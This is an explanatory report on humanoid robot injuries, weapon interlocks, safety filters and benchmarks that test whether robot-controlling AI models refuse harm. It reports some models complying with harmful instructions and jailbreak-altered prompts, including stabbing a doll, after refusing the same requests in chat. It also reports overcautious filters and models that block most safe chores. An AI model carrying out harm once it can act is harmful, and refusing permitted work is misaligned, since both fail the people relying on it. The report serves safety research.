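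### Children kicked at robot shows

Some venues in China have put humanoid robots in front of crowds without a fence. Renting out robots for performances has become a business there. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, described several injuries and cited forecasts that the rental market would grow tenfold in 2026, to 10 billion yuan.

The worst incident happened on 12 November 2025 but became widely known only in August 2026. A five-year-old girl was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten when a Unitree humanoid kicked her in the face. Her mother, who watched the museum's video several times, told 紫牛新闻 (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026) that a staff member steered the robot towards the children. It then took two steps forward and spun with its leg raised, while the girl stood still. She lost two milk teeth from the kick,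 one of them on the spot, and two more teeth fell out during later treatment. She also needed three stitches.

The museum said the robot was in a rehearsal, not a scheduled show, and that its operator had misjudged the safe distance and given it a wrong command. The family asked for the operator's training records and the robot's log, but had received neither by late August. They later reached a settlement. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, another automatically written database entry, attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". Operator error is more likely, because both the mother and the museum describe a person at the controls.

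On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot, probably a Unitree G1, was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the exact cause as not established. The boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Lim (2026) wrote in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy had leaned in close during the kick, and that a dancing G1 had injured another child with its arm at a festival in March.

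Operator error does not explain every case. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

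None of these reports suggests that software picked out a person to hurt. The kicks in Xiangyang and Urumqi were show moves that the robots would have performed the same way in an empty room. A speed limit would have prevented both injuries. By ISO's shortcut, a 32-kilogram robot has an effective mass of 16 kg, so it may approach an adult's face at no more than 0.13 metres per second. If only a 2-kilogram foot is counted, the limit rises to 0.20 metres per second. At these speeds a kick across half a metre takes two and a half to four seconds, which is too slow for an exciting martial arts show. No comparable figure exists for a child's face because the Mainz volunteers were all adults.

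A barrier would have been cheaper, but neither venue had one. The manager of another amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff ban large, fast movements near children and post a safety guard at every performance. He said the industry has no common rules on how far back spectators should stand or whether operators need a licence, so safety depends on each venue's self-discipline.

### Standards for robots that balance

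ISO's factory rules were not meant for these shows. ISO 10218-2 excludes police and military uses and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). BSI, the British standards body, listed the remaining gaps in standards for balancing robots in industry. One standard covers driverless trucks but excludes balancing robots, another covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and a third does not apply to factories.

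A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should close this gap for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft by June 2026. The committee was still reviewing it then, and ISO drafts normally need further rounds of voting before publication. Employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics, which both make humanoid robots, help lead the American delegation.

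According to ISO, the draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it would not have covered the museum or the amusement park. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and its notes give military robots as an example of machines outside its scope. Most of the armed ground robots in Ukraine would be excluded for both reasons.

ISO 13482, which covers robots in homes and public places, dates from 2014 and is under revision. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reported that the proposed update covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. A robot maker could therefore follow the updated standard in full and still not know how fast a humanoid may swing its leg next to a child.

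### Why a force cap does not stop a gun or a knife

A robot could obey every limit in ISO/TS 15066 while shooting someone, because the force limits were written for accidents in which the robot's own body does the damage. Pulling the trigger of a typical pistol takes about 25 N, less than a tenth of the 280 N that a robot may briefly apply to someone's chest. The trigger moves about a centimetre, so the robot's finger supplies a quarter of a joule at most. An 8-gram bullet at 350 metres per second carries 490 joules, about 300 times the energy in the worked example, and that energy comes from the gunpowder, not the robot's joints.

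The guard robot in the warehouse yard needs even less strength, because an electrical signal fires its launcher. A robot can also scald someone by tipping a pan of boiling water over them slowly and gently, because the water's heat causes the injury.

Designers could make a robot's fingers too weak to pull a typical trigger. The first Phantom humanoid reportedly had such hands by accident. A hand with a grip of 20 N can still hold an object of about 2 kg if the surface is not slippery, but it would fail at tight lids and heavy tools. It might also still fire some target pistols, which have triggers much lighter than 20 N. And since the robot could press a trigger with something other than its finger, every other part that could do so would have to be weak too.

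With a knife, unlike a gun, the robot's arm supplies the energy, but the blade concentrates it on a small area. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO's force values assume a contact area of up to one square centimetre. The permitted force and speed shrink in proportion to the area, so for a knife point of one square millimetre, both fall to a hundredth of their values at one square centimetre. The arm in the worked example could then approach a person at only six millimetres per second and push with no more than 1.4 N, which is too little force to slice bread.

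An arm that keeps its ordinary limits when it picks up a knife is therefore dangerous. Pressing with 10 N, a fourteenth of the sustained limit for the chest, it would exert 1,000 N per square centimetre at the knife's point. According to Zanella and colleagues, a needle causes sharp pain at that pressure. A separate controller could enforce the stricter limit, but it would need a signal that the hand is holding a blade.

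### Hardware limits on a weapon

Limits on the weapon itself are more promising. Feng and colleagues argue for combining software designed not to issue unsafe commands with hardware that blocks any it does issue. Their argument is about robots in general, but it also applies to a launcher, which fires on a single electrical signal.

The simplest measure is to build a robot with nowhere to attach a weapon and no wiring that could fire one. A software fault or a hacker then can't make it fire anything, and a buyer who wants an armed robot has to do some engineering first. The amount of work depends on the robot. The Dallas police armed a bomb-disposal robot, and a flat back with screw holes makes a weapon easier to attach.

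If a robot must carry a weapon, its makers can keep the firing circuit separate from its computer. The guard robot's launcher would have its own battery and its own radio receiver, with no wire from the computer that drives the wheels and interprets the camera pictures. A false alarm might then send the robot towards the deaf employee, but could not make it spray him. The separation must be complete, because a fault or an intruder may reach the launcher through a shared maintenance port or power supply.

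The separate circuit does not stop the robot from aiming. If the robot's computer still turns the launcher, the operator may approve a shot at one man while the software is swinging the barrel towards another. Mechanical stops can limit how far the launcher turns and so keep it from ever pointing in a given direction, such as at the street. But when two people are standing in the same direction, the stops cannot block a shot at one and allow a shot at the other.

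Requiring two independent signals guards against a single failure. In the strict interlock that the Defense Department's guide describes, one signal arms the weapon and another fires it. Suppose each appears by mistake on one patrol in a thousand. If the mistakes are unrelated, both will appear together on about one patrol in a million. But if the same program sends both signals, or one power surge sets off both, the chance could still be one in a thousand. Two guards who look at the same blurred picture may likewise both think they see a crowbar. A switch can also stick in the "on" position without anyone noticing, leaving only the other switch as protection, so somebody has to test each one separately.

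A physical key is the easiest of these limits to understand. As long as the key is in a guard's pocket and the lock breaks the firing circuit, no message over the network can arm the launcher. Whoever turns the key can also be held responsible for arming the robot. But if the guard turns it at the start of the night shift, the robot stays armed until morning, and only the other limits remain. If the guard waits for an emergency, the launcher may be armed too late to help the watchman, who has only seconds. A switch that arms the robot only while someone holds it down avoids leaving it armed all night, but that person has to stay at the controls.

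All of these measures apply only to a built-in weapon, and a determined owner may be able to remove them.

### When the robot picks up the weapon

An ordinary pistol has none of the interlocks above. It may have a safety catch, but a capable robot hand can move that small lever as easily as a human hand can. According to Feedbagel's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China*, a summary of news reports, a humanoid called Max has already fired a BB gun at its owner in an experiment in the United States. A BB gun is much less dangerous than a pistol, but it is also made for human hands.

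One remedy is to build a lock into the gun. Some manufacturers have developed pistols that unlock only for a registered fingerprint or face, and such a pistol would stay locked in a robot's hand. Most guns in circulation lack this feature. Storing guns in a locked cabinet keeps them from robots that do not know the code, as well as from children.

Tools are harder to limit, because people want robots to use them. Many nail guns can fire only when the tip is pressed against a surface. This stops nails from flying across the room, but the gun can also fire when the tip is pressed against a person's leg. Kitchen knives have no such safety mechanism.

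Designers could instead give up the general-purpose hand. A robot whose wrist ends in a special coupling can hold only tools made to fit it, and its maker can decline to make a knife. A soft gripper without separate fingers can carry parcels but would struggle to reach inside a trigger guard. These hard limits may barely reduce the usefulness of a delivery or warehouse robot, but they would remove the main reason to buy a household humanoid, which is that it can use the things people already own.

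A robot with capable hands therefore needs some way to tell a pistol from a power drill before it squeezes the trigger, and a carrot from a finger before it moves the knife. Motor limits can't make these distinctions, although a camera and software might.

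## Can software block a violent action before the robot carries it out?

Software can treat a command differently depending on what the robot is holding and who is in front of it. Many times a second, the planner proposes a command, such as "turn the launcher left at 35 degrees per second", and a safety filter uses the latest sensor readings to check whether the command would break a rule. The filter then passes the command on, changes it just enough to comply, or replaces it with a safe action such as a stop.

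A filter of this kind saved a student pilot in May 2016 (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The student passed out in a hard turn while flying an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The software detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled it out of the dive.

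The software had no information about why the pilot had stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a filter can work the same way whether its commands come from a pilot, a conventional program or an AI model. Engineers can verify the filter alone, which is usually simpler than the planner, and they don't have to verify it again whenever the planner changes. The filter also helps against manipulation, because someone who manipulates a robot's AI model into aiming at a bystander still has to get the command past the filter.

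### Keeping a launcher pointed away from people

The guard robot might have a rule that its launcher must never point within 15 degrees of a person. The filter has to start slowing a fast-turning launcher before it reaches that limit, because the launcher takes time to stop.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, worked out a condition for this. They describe safety with a number h, which is positive while the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. This h is a "control barrier function". In its simplest form, the condition is

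dh/dt ≥ −a × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but the less margin remains, the more slowly it may shrink.

For the guard robot, let h be the angle between the launcher and the nearest person, minus the safe minimum of 15 degrees, and let a be 2 per second. At an angle of 25 degrees, h is 10, so the launcher may turn toward the person at no more than 20 degrees per second. If the planner commands 35, the filter reduces it to 20, but it leaves a command of 12 unchanged. At 16 degrees the limit is 2 degrees per second, and at 15 degrees the launcher may not turn any closer. If the angle reaches 10 degrees, h is −5 and the launcher must turn away at 10 degrees per second or more.

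The launcher can't cross the limit because h may not decrease once it reaches zero. Even if the launcher turns towards the limit as fast as the condition allows, the margin only shrinks exponentially, from 10 degrees to 1.4 after one second and 0.2 after two. Some earlier versions of the condition never let h decrease, so they would have stopped the launcher from turning towards a person even from the opposite side of the yard.

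The filter picks the permitted command closest to the planner's by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. In the version by Ames and colleagues, the command must meet the safety condition, even if the robot then makes less progress towards its goal. Related controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

People move too, which makes the rule harder to keep. A man who walks across the robot's view three metres away, at 1.4 metres per second, changes the angle by about 27 degrees per second. If he is walking towards the line of fire and the angle is 25 degrees, the launcher has to turn away at about 7 degrees per second so that the angle doesn't shrink faster than the limit of 20 degrees per second. At 15 degrees, it has to turn away at the full 27. If its motor can turn it at only 20 degrees per second, the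 launcher will break the rule whatever the filter commands.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. A designer therefore has to keep the machine out of any state in which breaking the rule has become unavoidable. For the launcher, that means a wider angle or a faster motor. In a crowd, there may be no safe direction to aim. If people stand all around the robot less than 30 degrees apart, every direction is within 15 degrees of someone, and the filter needs some other safe action, such as disconnecting the firing circuit.

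### Rules about order and timing

Angles and distances suit a barrier function because they change continuously. Other rules concern the order of events, such as "never fire within five seconds of the first warning". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes filters for such rules, called shields.

The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "next", and adds a rough model of how the surroundings can change. A program then treats the robot's work as a game against its surroundings, assuming the worst changes that the model allows. It finds every state from which such changes could make the robot break the rule whatever it does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to one of those states.

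The paper's main example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds, letting in up to two litres per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The same reasoning can severely restrict a weapon. Suppose the guard robot's launcher must never be armed while anyone is within three metres, disarming takes two seconds, and a person can run at five metres per second. Someone could run ten metres while the launcher is being disarmed, so the shield has to block arming whenever anyone is closer than 13 metres. With the man at the fence nine metres away, the robot couldn't arm its launcher.

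A shield can either give the planner a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the planner has chosen it. The second method works even with a finished AI planner, without retraining. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the robot will never break the rule and that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation. Both proofs depend on the shield's model of the environment. If more water can flow into the tank than the model assumes, such as three litres per second, the shield may let it overflow.

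A shield's logic also can't enforce some conditions. It can ensure that the robot plays a warning before firing, but it can't ensure that everyone hears the warning, since an employee may be deaf.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also keep a second controller ready to take over, instead of correcting individual commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the standard design, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the machine approaches an unsafe state. The F-16's system worked similarly, with the pilot as the unverified controller.

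Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on a single computer chip. They used a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The neural network ran in one part under Linux, a large operating system with many possible entry points for an attacker. The monitor and the backup ran in another, which also handled the sensors and motors. In tests on a rover and on an upright pendulum that falls over without constant control, the backup prevented failures caused by the neural network.

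This isolation could make a safety filter a hard limit. An attacker who takes over the Linux section, or an AI model that rewrites its own files there, cannot change the software that has final control of the motors unless the hypervisor has a flaw. But Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable.

The backup also needs a safe action to take, which is harder to find for a walking robot than for the wheeled guard robot. Despite these difficulties, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection because engineers still cannot fully verify realistic systems that contain learned software.

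### When the sensing or the model is wrong

The proofs that barrier functions, shields and backup controllers keep a robot to the rule all assume that the designer's model of the robot and its surroundings is right and that the robot's sensor readings are correct. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantees no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

Designers can add a safety margin for errors of a known size. If the guard robot's camera may misjudge a person's direction by up to 5 degrees, a limit of 20 degrees keeps the launcher at least 15 degrees away from the person. But no margin protects a person whom the camera misses completely. If the night watchman is just outside the camera's view, the filter will leave him out of its calculations. Even if those calculations are correct, the robot could turn its launcher away from the man at the fence and straight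 at the watchman.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measured how a barrier filter performs with imperfect sensing. The robot was an arm controlled by π0.5, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to complete tabletop tasks without disturbing a particular object, such as a glass. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task completion hardly changed. The test counted a shift of just over a millimetre as a collision. The share of runs in which the arm touched the object fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a real arm, the filter reduced contacts from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16, and completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

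Better sensing would have prevented only some of the remaining collisions. In the simulated condition where the object moved furthest, the arm collided in 46.0% of runs without the filter and 22.4% with it. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion lowered the filtered rate only to 18.4%. Some of the rest may have happened because the filter only approximates how the arm's links move and does not guard the elbow or upper arm. In six of 624 runs, the filter protected the wrong object because another AI model had misnamed the one it should have protected.

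The objects in this test moved at five centimetres per second, and a person walks almost thirty times as fast. The filter updated the object's position four times a second, and between updates the man walking past the launcher would move almost 7 degrees, nearly half of his safe angle. Whenever Agarwal's filter could find no safe command, it passed on the planner's original one. This may be acceptable when an arm might knock over a glass, but it would be the worst possible choice for a launcher in a crowd.

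### Violence is harder to define than distance

A robot can cut bread or a person with the same knife speed, force and path, so a filter that checks only those quantities can't distinguish the two actions.

A designer could replace "do not stab anyone" with a rule that a filter can measure, such as "keep the blade at least half a metre from every person". That would prevent most stabbings, but it would also stop the robot from slicing bread while a child stands at the counter. The robot could still lock someone in a burning room or pour drain cleaner into a drinking glass. A ban on pushing people would likewise keep the robot from shoving a toddler out of the way of a car. When a care robot turns a patient over in bed, whether this is care or assault may depend on the patient's consent, which isn't a physical quantity.

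A built-in launcher is an easier case because there is rarely an innocent reason to aim one at a person. The 15-degree rule would prevent the robot from firing at people or threatening them by taking aim. But an exception for attackers would again require judging intent. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a filter meant to check each attack against the laws of war. It would depend on similar judgements.

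Some researchers now let people state a filter's rule in ordinary language and use an AI model to interpret it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that such filters reduced collisions in tests. But collisions remained frequent in two tasks involving grabbing and wiping when the filters worked from camera images instead of exact positions. The rules in these tests were about avoiding obstacles, which is much easier to define than avoiding violence.

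### Filters that check instructions and plans

Other filters check the instruction or the plan before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes one of them, RoboGuard. Its designers give it safety rules and a description of the robot in advance. RoboGuard then adjusts the AI model's plan to satisfy the rules while keeping as much of the plan as possible.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules catch only the dangers their writers thought of. In the paper's filter, SafeGate, an AI model lists the possible hazards of a command, given the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. A conventional program then compares the list with a library of known hazards and approves the command, rejects it or asks for more information. For example, SafeGate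 asks for more information if someone orders the robot to take an unspecified bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, since the bottle could contain anything.

The team compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, another rule-based filter called SELP, and two general AI models that simply judged each command. The 230 test commands covered moving objects, getting around and helping people. Of these, 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe, and most of the rest were ambiguous. A request for more information counted as blocking the command.

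| Filter | Unsafe commands blocked, of 100 | Safe commands wrongly blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 100 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 73 |
| SELP | 74 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 61 | 21 |

SafeGate's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same team wrote the filter, its first library of hazards and the test. The two general models are also old, so their many false refusals may not be typical of current models.

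*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published filters under the same conditions. GPT-4o, an AI model, planned chores for a robot in a simulated home. The researchers gave it 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which they altered in several ways to trick the model into obeying. The results below cover the strictest filter and some of the milder ones.

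| Filter | Unsafe instructions that ended in harm | Safe instructions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 0% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction only | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction and camera image | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| RoboSafe, AI-written rules for each action | 5.8% | 91.0% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but with it the robot completed only 11.3% of the safe chores, compared with 64.8% without a filter. The checks also took about 23 seconds per chore. Most owners would probably switch RoboSafe off, because it would block about 45 of every 50 safe chores they asked for, compared with one or two for Llama Guard when given only the instruction.

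But strictness explains only some of the differences. Llama Guard, given only the instruction, did better than AgentSpec on both measures, so a better filter can prevent more harm without blocking more safe chores.

Llama Guard missed more harmful instructions when it was also shown the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a harmless-looking room may distract the filter from a dangerous instruction. This is a bad sign for a guard robot, which has to judge people mainly from camera images. The test involved household dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, so it is only indirect evidence of how well these filters would recognise an assault.

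A single check at the start can also go out of date. A filter that checks only the instruction could correctly approve "slice the bread" and then do nothing when a child puts a hand on the cutting board. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials of a system that checks actions in advance and keeps monitoring them afterwards. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions, and other systems that checked in advance did equally well. When conditions changed during a task, the robot carried on unsafely every time without monitoring, and in 22.2% of cases with it. The system detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose during a task, but the other systems detected none.

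## Do the AI models that drive robots refuse to hurt people?

A trained refusal comes from the AI model itself rather than from a safety filter. A chatbot will usually decline to help with an assault, and the same model should also decline to commit one when it controls a robot. Several tests from 2026 compared how models responded in these two settings, and some models refused far less often when they controlled a robot than in conversation.

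### How a language model comes to move a robot

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Engineers can turn that text into movement by giving the model a list of functions such as "pick up" and "place". The model writes a short program that calls them, and conventional software moves the robot's arm. Alternatively, the model receives new camera images at every step and outputs the next position of the gripper or the next angle of each joint.

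General-purpose models can now drive robots without robot-specific training, but not always safely. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that the researchers halted hardware tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because the model repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was injured.

A vision-language-action model is built to control robots. Its developers usually start with a model that handles images and text, then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks until it produces motor commands. Google's Gemini Robotics 2 combines two models, as Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A reasoning model handles conversation with people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a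 demonstration in which the reasoning model directed a four-legged robot to fetch a snack.

Reasoning models learn to refuse mostly from conversations, but vision-language-action models learn to move from demonstrations, which may not include any refusals. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a real robot arm that had been trained only on safe tasks. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of closely matched dangerous ones. When the researchers added refusals to the training, completion of dangerous tasks fell to 0.4%, and the arm's performance on safe tasks did not drop. The 0.4% excludes dangerous tasks that the arm began but failed to complete, for example because it lost its grip.

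A model can also learn not to start a prohibited task but still fail to stop one that is already under way. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that several models no longer carried out a prohibited task from the beginning but still finished it when they took over halfway through.

### Robot constitutions

Developers can also give a model a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives with every request. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write such rules and built a set of test questions called ASIMOV to measure whether the rules help.

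The team at Google DeepMind started with video frames of ordinary homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing cameras. An AI model proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then generated several situations for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, grasping a chainsaw to cut up a table is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner plates.

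Other questions came from records of injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023, and from ethical dilemmas, some based on science fiction. People voted on which instructions were undesirable, and the score is how often a model agreed with the voters.

The rules came from the same process as the pictures. Some are specific, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Others are broad, such as putting human safety above efficiency or refusing harmful orders even from someone in authority. The team also had a model look for situations where a rule would give a bad result and then amend the rule. For instance, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could keep a surgical robot from operating. The amended version allows the robot to minimise harm instead.

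With that amendment, "minimise harm" could permit an armed guard robot to spray the man at the fence to protect the watchman, if the robot predicted that the man was about to attack. The original law is no clearer here, because it forbids a robot both to injure a human and to let one come to harm through inaction.

The table gives some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. In the second test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution if it had one. Guessing would score about 50%.

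| Constitution | Ordinary test | Test with reversed values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. In the ordinary test, the 128 rules improved the score by only four percentage points, and the model's answers still differed from people's on about one instruction in eight. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the question was whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule.

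The long constitution helped much more when the model's own values were reversed. A specific rule like "do not leave the fenced area" depends less on the model's idea of goodness than an appeal to be good does. But the 128 amended rules run to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and reading them before each decision would slow a robot down.

A model can misapply even a clear rule. In a live trial, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand lying on a cutting board, but it also objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

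The model that has to obey a constitution also interprets it, so a constitution is not a hard limit. Sermanet and colleagues recommend putting the rules in a separate, protected "safety brain", a second model that checks every command. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on dangerous commands from seven driving situations. The second model caught five of the seven without rules or other aids, and all seven with some of the constitutions.

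### Recognising danger in words and on video

A model can't refuse to cause an injury that it doesn't foresee. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how well models foresee injuries, using a second version of ASIMOV. It contains 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. It also has 287 short, AI-generated videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, and 164 pictures that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. Five people judged each scenario and video, and the team discarded any on which the five disagreed too much.

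GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, picked the most likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting the effects of an action, and the best score for judging whether an action would raise or lower the risk was 74%. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. The drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

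The models also had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A man walking towards the night watchman covers about a metre in that time, which could determine whether the watchman warns him or hits him.

The models did worst at respecting the robot's own limits. For example, a model had to point to the objects that a robot could safely pick up if it could lift no more than 20 kilograms. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers included an object that broke the rule. After training on only 200 more examples, one of Google's robotics models had the lowest rate of violations, so this weakness may be fairly easy to reduce.

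Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026, outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. However, in the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

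*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen models on 1,632 tasks based on AI-generated video. Each model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or calling a human, then explain the risk and propose the next action. Leading commercial models almost never went ahead with a plainly harmful goal. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.4% of those with a single picture and 1.3% of those with a sequence of pictures. RoboBrain 2.0-7B, an open model made for robots, went ahead in 24.8% of the single-picture tests and 83.5% of the sequence tests.

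Those low rates came with a lot of unnecessary caution. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results but got the whole decision right in only 56.1% of single-picture tasks and 61.5% of sequences. When a single-picture task was safe to carry out immediately, it chose some other response 49.2% of the time.

Extra safety training had the same trade-off. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model on 40,000 examples, which cut its acceptance of harmful goals in the sequences from 78.5% to zero. But the share of safe tasks that it did not simply carry out rose from 10.5% to 71.9%, so a guard robot with this model might avoid harming people mainly by repeatedly calling its supervisor.

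### Refusing in conversation, complying in control

In all of these questions, the models were only asked to judge an action, not to perform it. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested models as robot planners, and every model failed its safety checks. The models accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. They also labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Those models are now old, but a similar bias in the guard robot would count against a deaf employee who did not answer its warning.

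*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that models followed harmful instructions 54.4% of the time on average. It suggests that the output format may be partly responsible. Robot software usually needs commands in a fixed format, and earlier research found that models refuse less reliably when they can't answer in free text.

The clearest comparison of models' words and actions is *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven leading models on five harmful tasks, first as written requests and then as instructions to a two-armed robot. Only one task was openly violent. In it, the robot had to stab an object that was not a loaf of bread, in this case a baby doll. The other four tasks sounded ordinary but were dangerous, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach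 and ammonia into the same cup.

The models refused 73% of the written requests. When they controlled a simulated robot by giving positions for its grippers, they refused 19%. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. In simulation, the models still refused only 18% when the researchers told them what the objects were, so missing information does not explain the drop.

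The results for the doll are more encouraging than the average. On the real robot, the models refused to stab the doll in 70 of 118 trials. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol never refused in their combined 40 trials, while the other four models refused in 70 of 78, or about 90%. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. This is a sensible reason to refuse for a robot that may meet real infants.

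The two Sol models failed in different ways. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll and described it as something like a white bag. Training a model to refuse violence won't help if it doesn't recognise that its target is a person. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll in three attempts and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused every written request to do so. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, so the test can't establish that either model would stab a person, but it does show that a model's written refusals are poor evidence of how it will act when given a knife.

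The models also seldom refused midway through a task. Only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came after it had started, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been visible from the first picture.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) looked for a cause in the software that connects a model to a robot. GPT-6 Astra controlled a small robot arm and received instructions such as putting a knife in a toy basket. At each step, the software prompted the model only for the next movement towards the user's goal. The model had an option to give up if the goal was impossible, but no option to refuse if the goal was wrong.

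Astra did not refuse the task in any of the 15 trials. It completed the harmful task in four and failed in the other 11 only because it handled the objects badly. It mentioned the possible harm in 3 of its 464 replies. But when Grover showed it the starting pictures and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless versions. Being asked probably prompted it to consider safety.

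Grover also cites an earlier round of the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra stabbed the doll in 17 of 20 attempts. In the later round, Astra and three other models failed to refuse only eight times in total. Different settings may explain the change, in which case a model's refusal rate depends as much on the settings as on the model.

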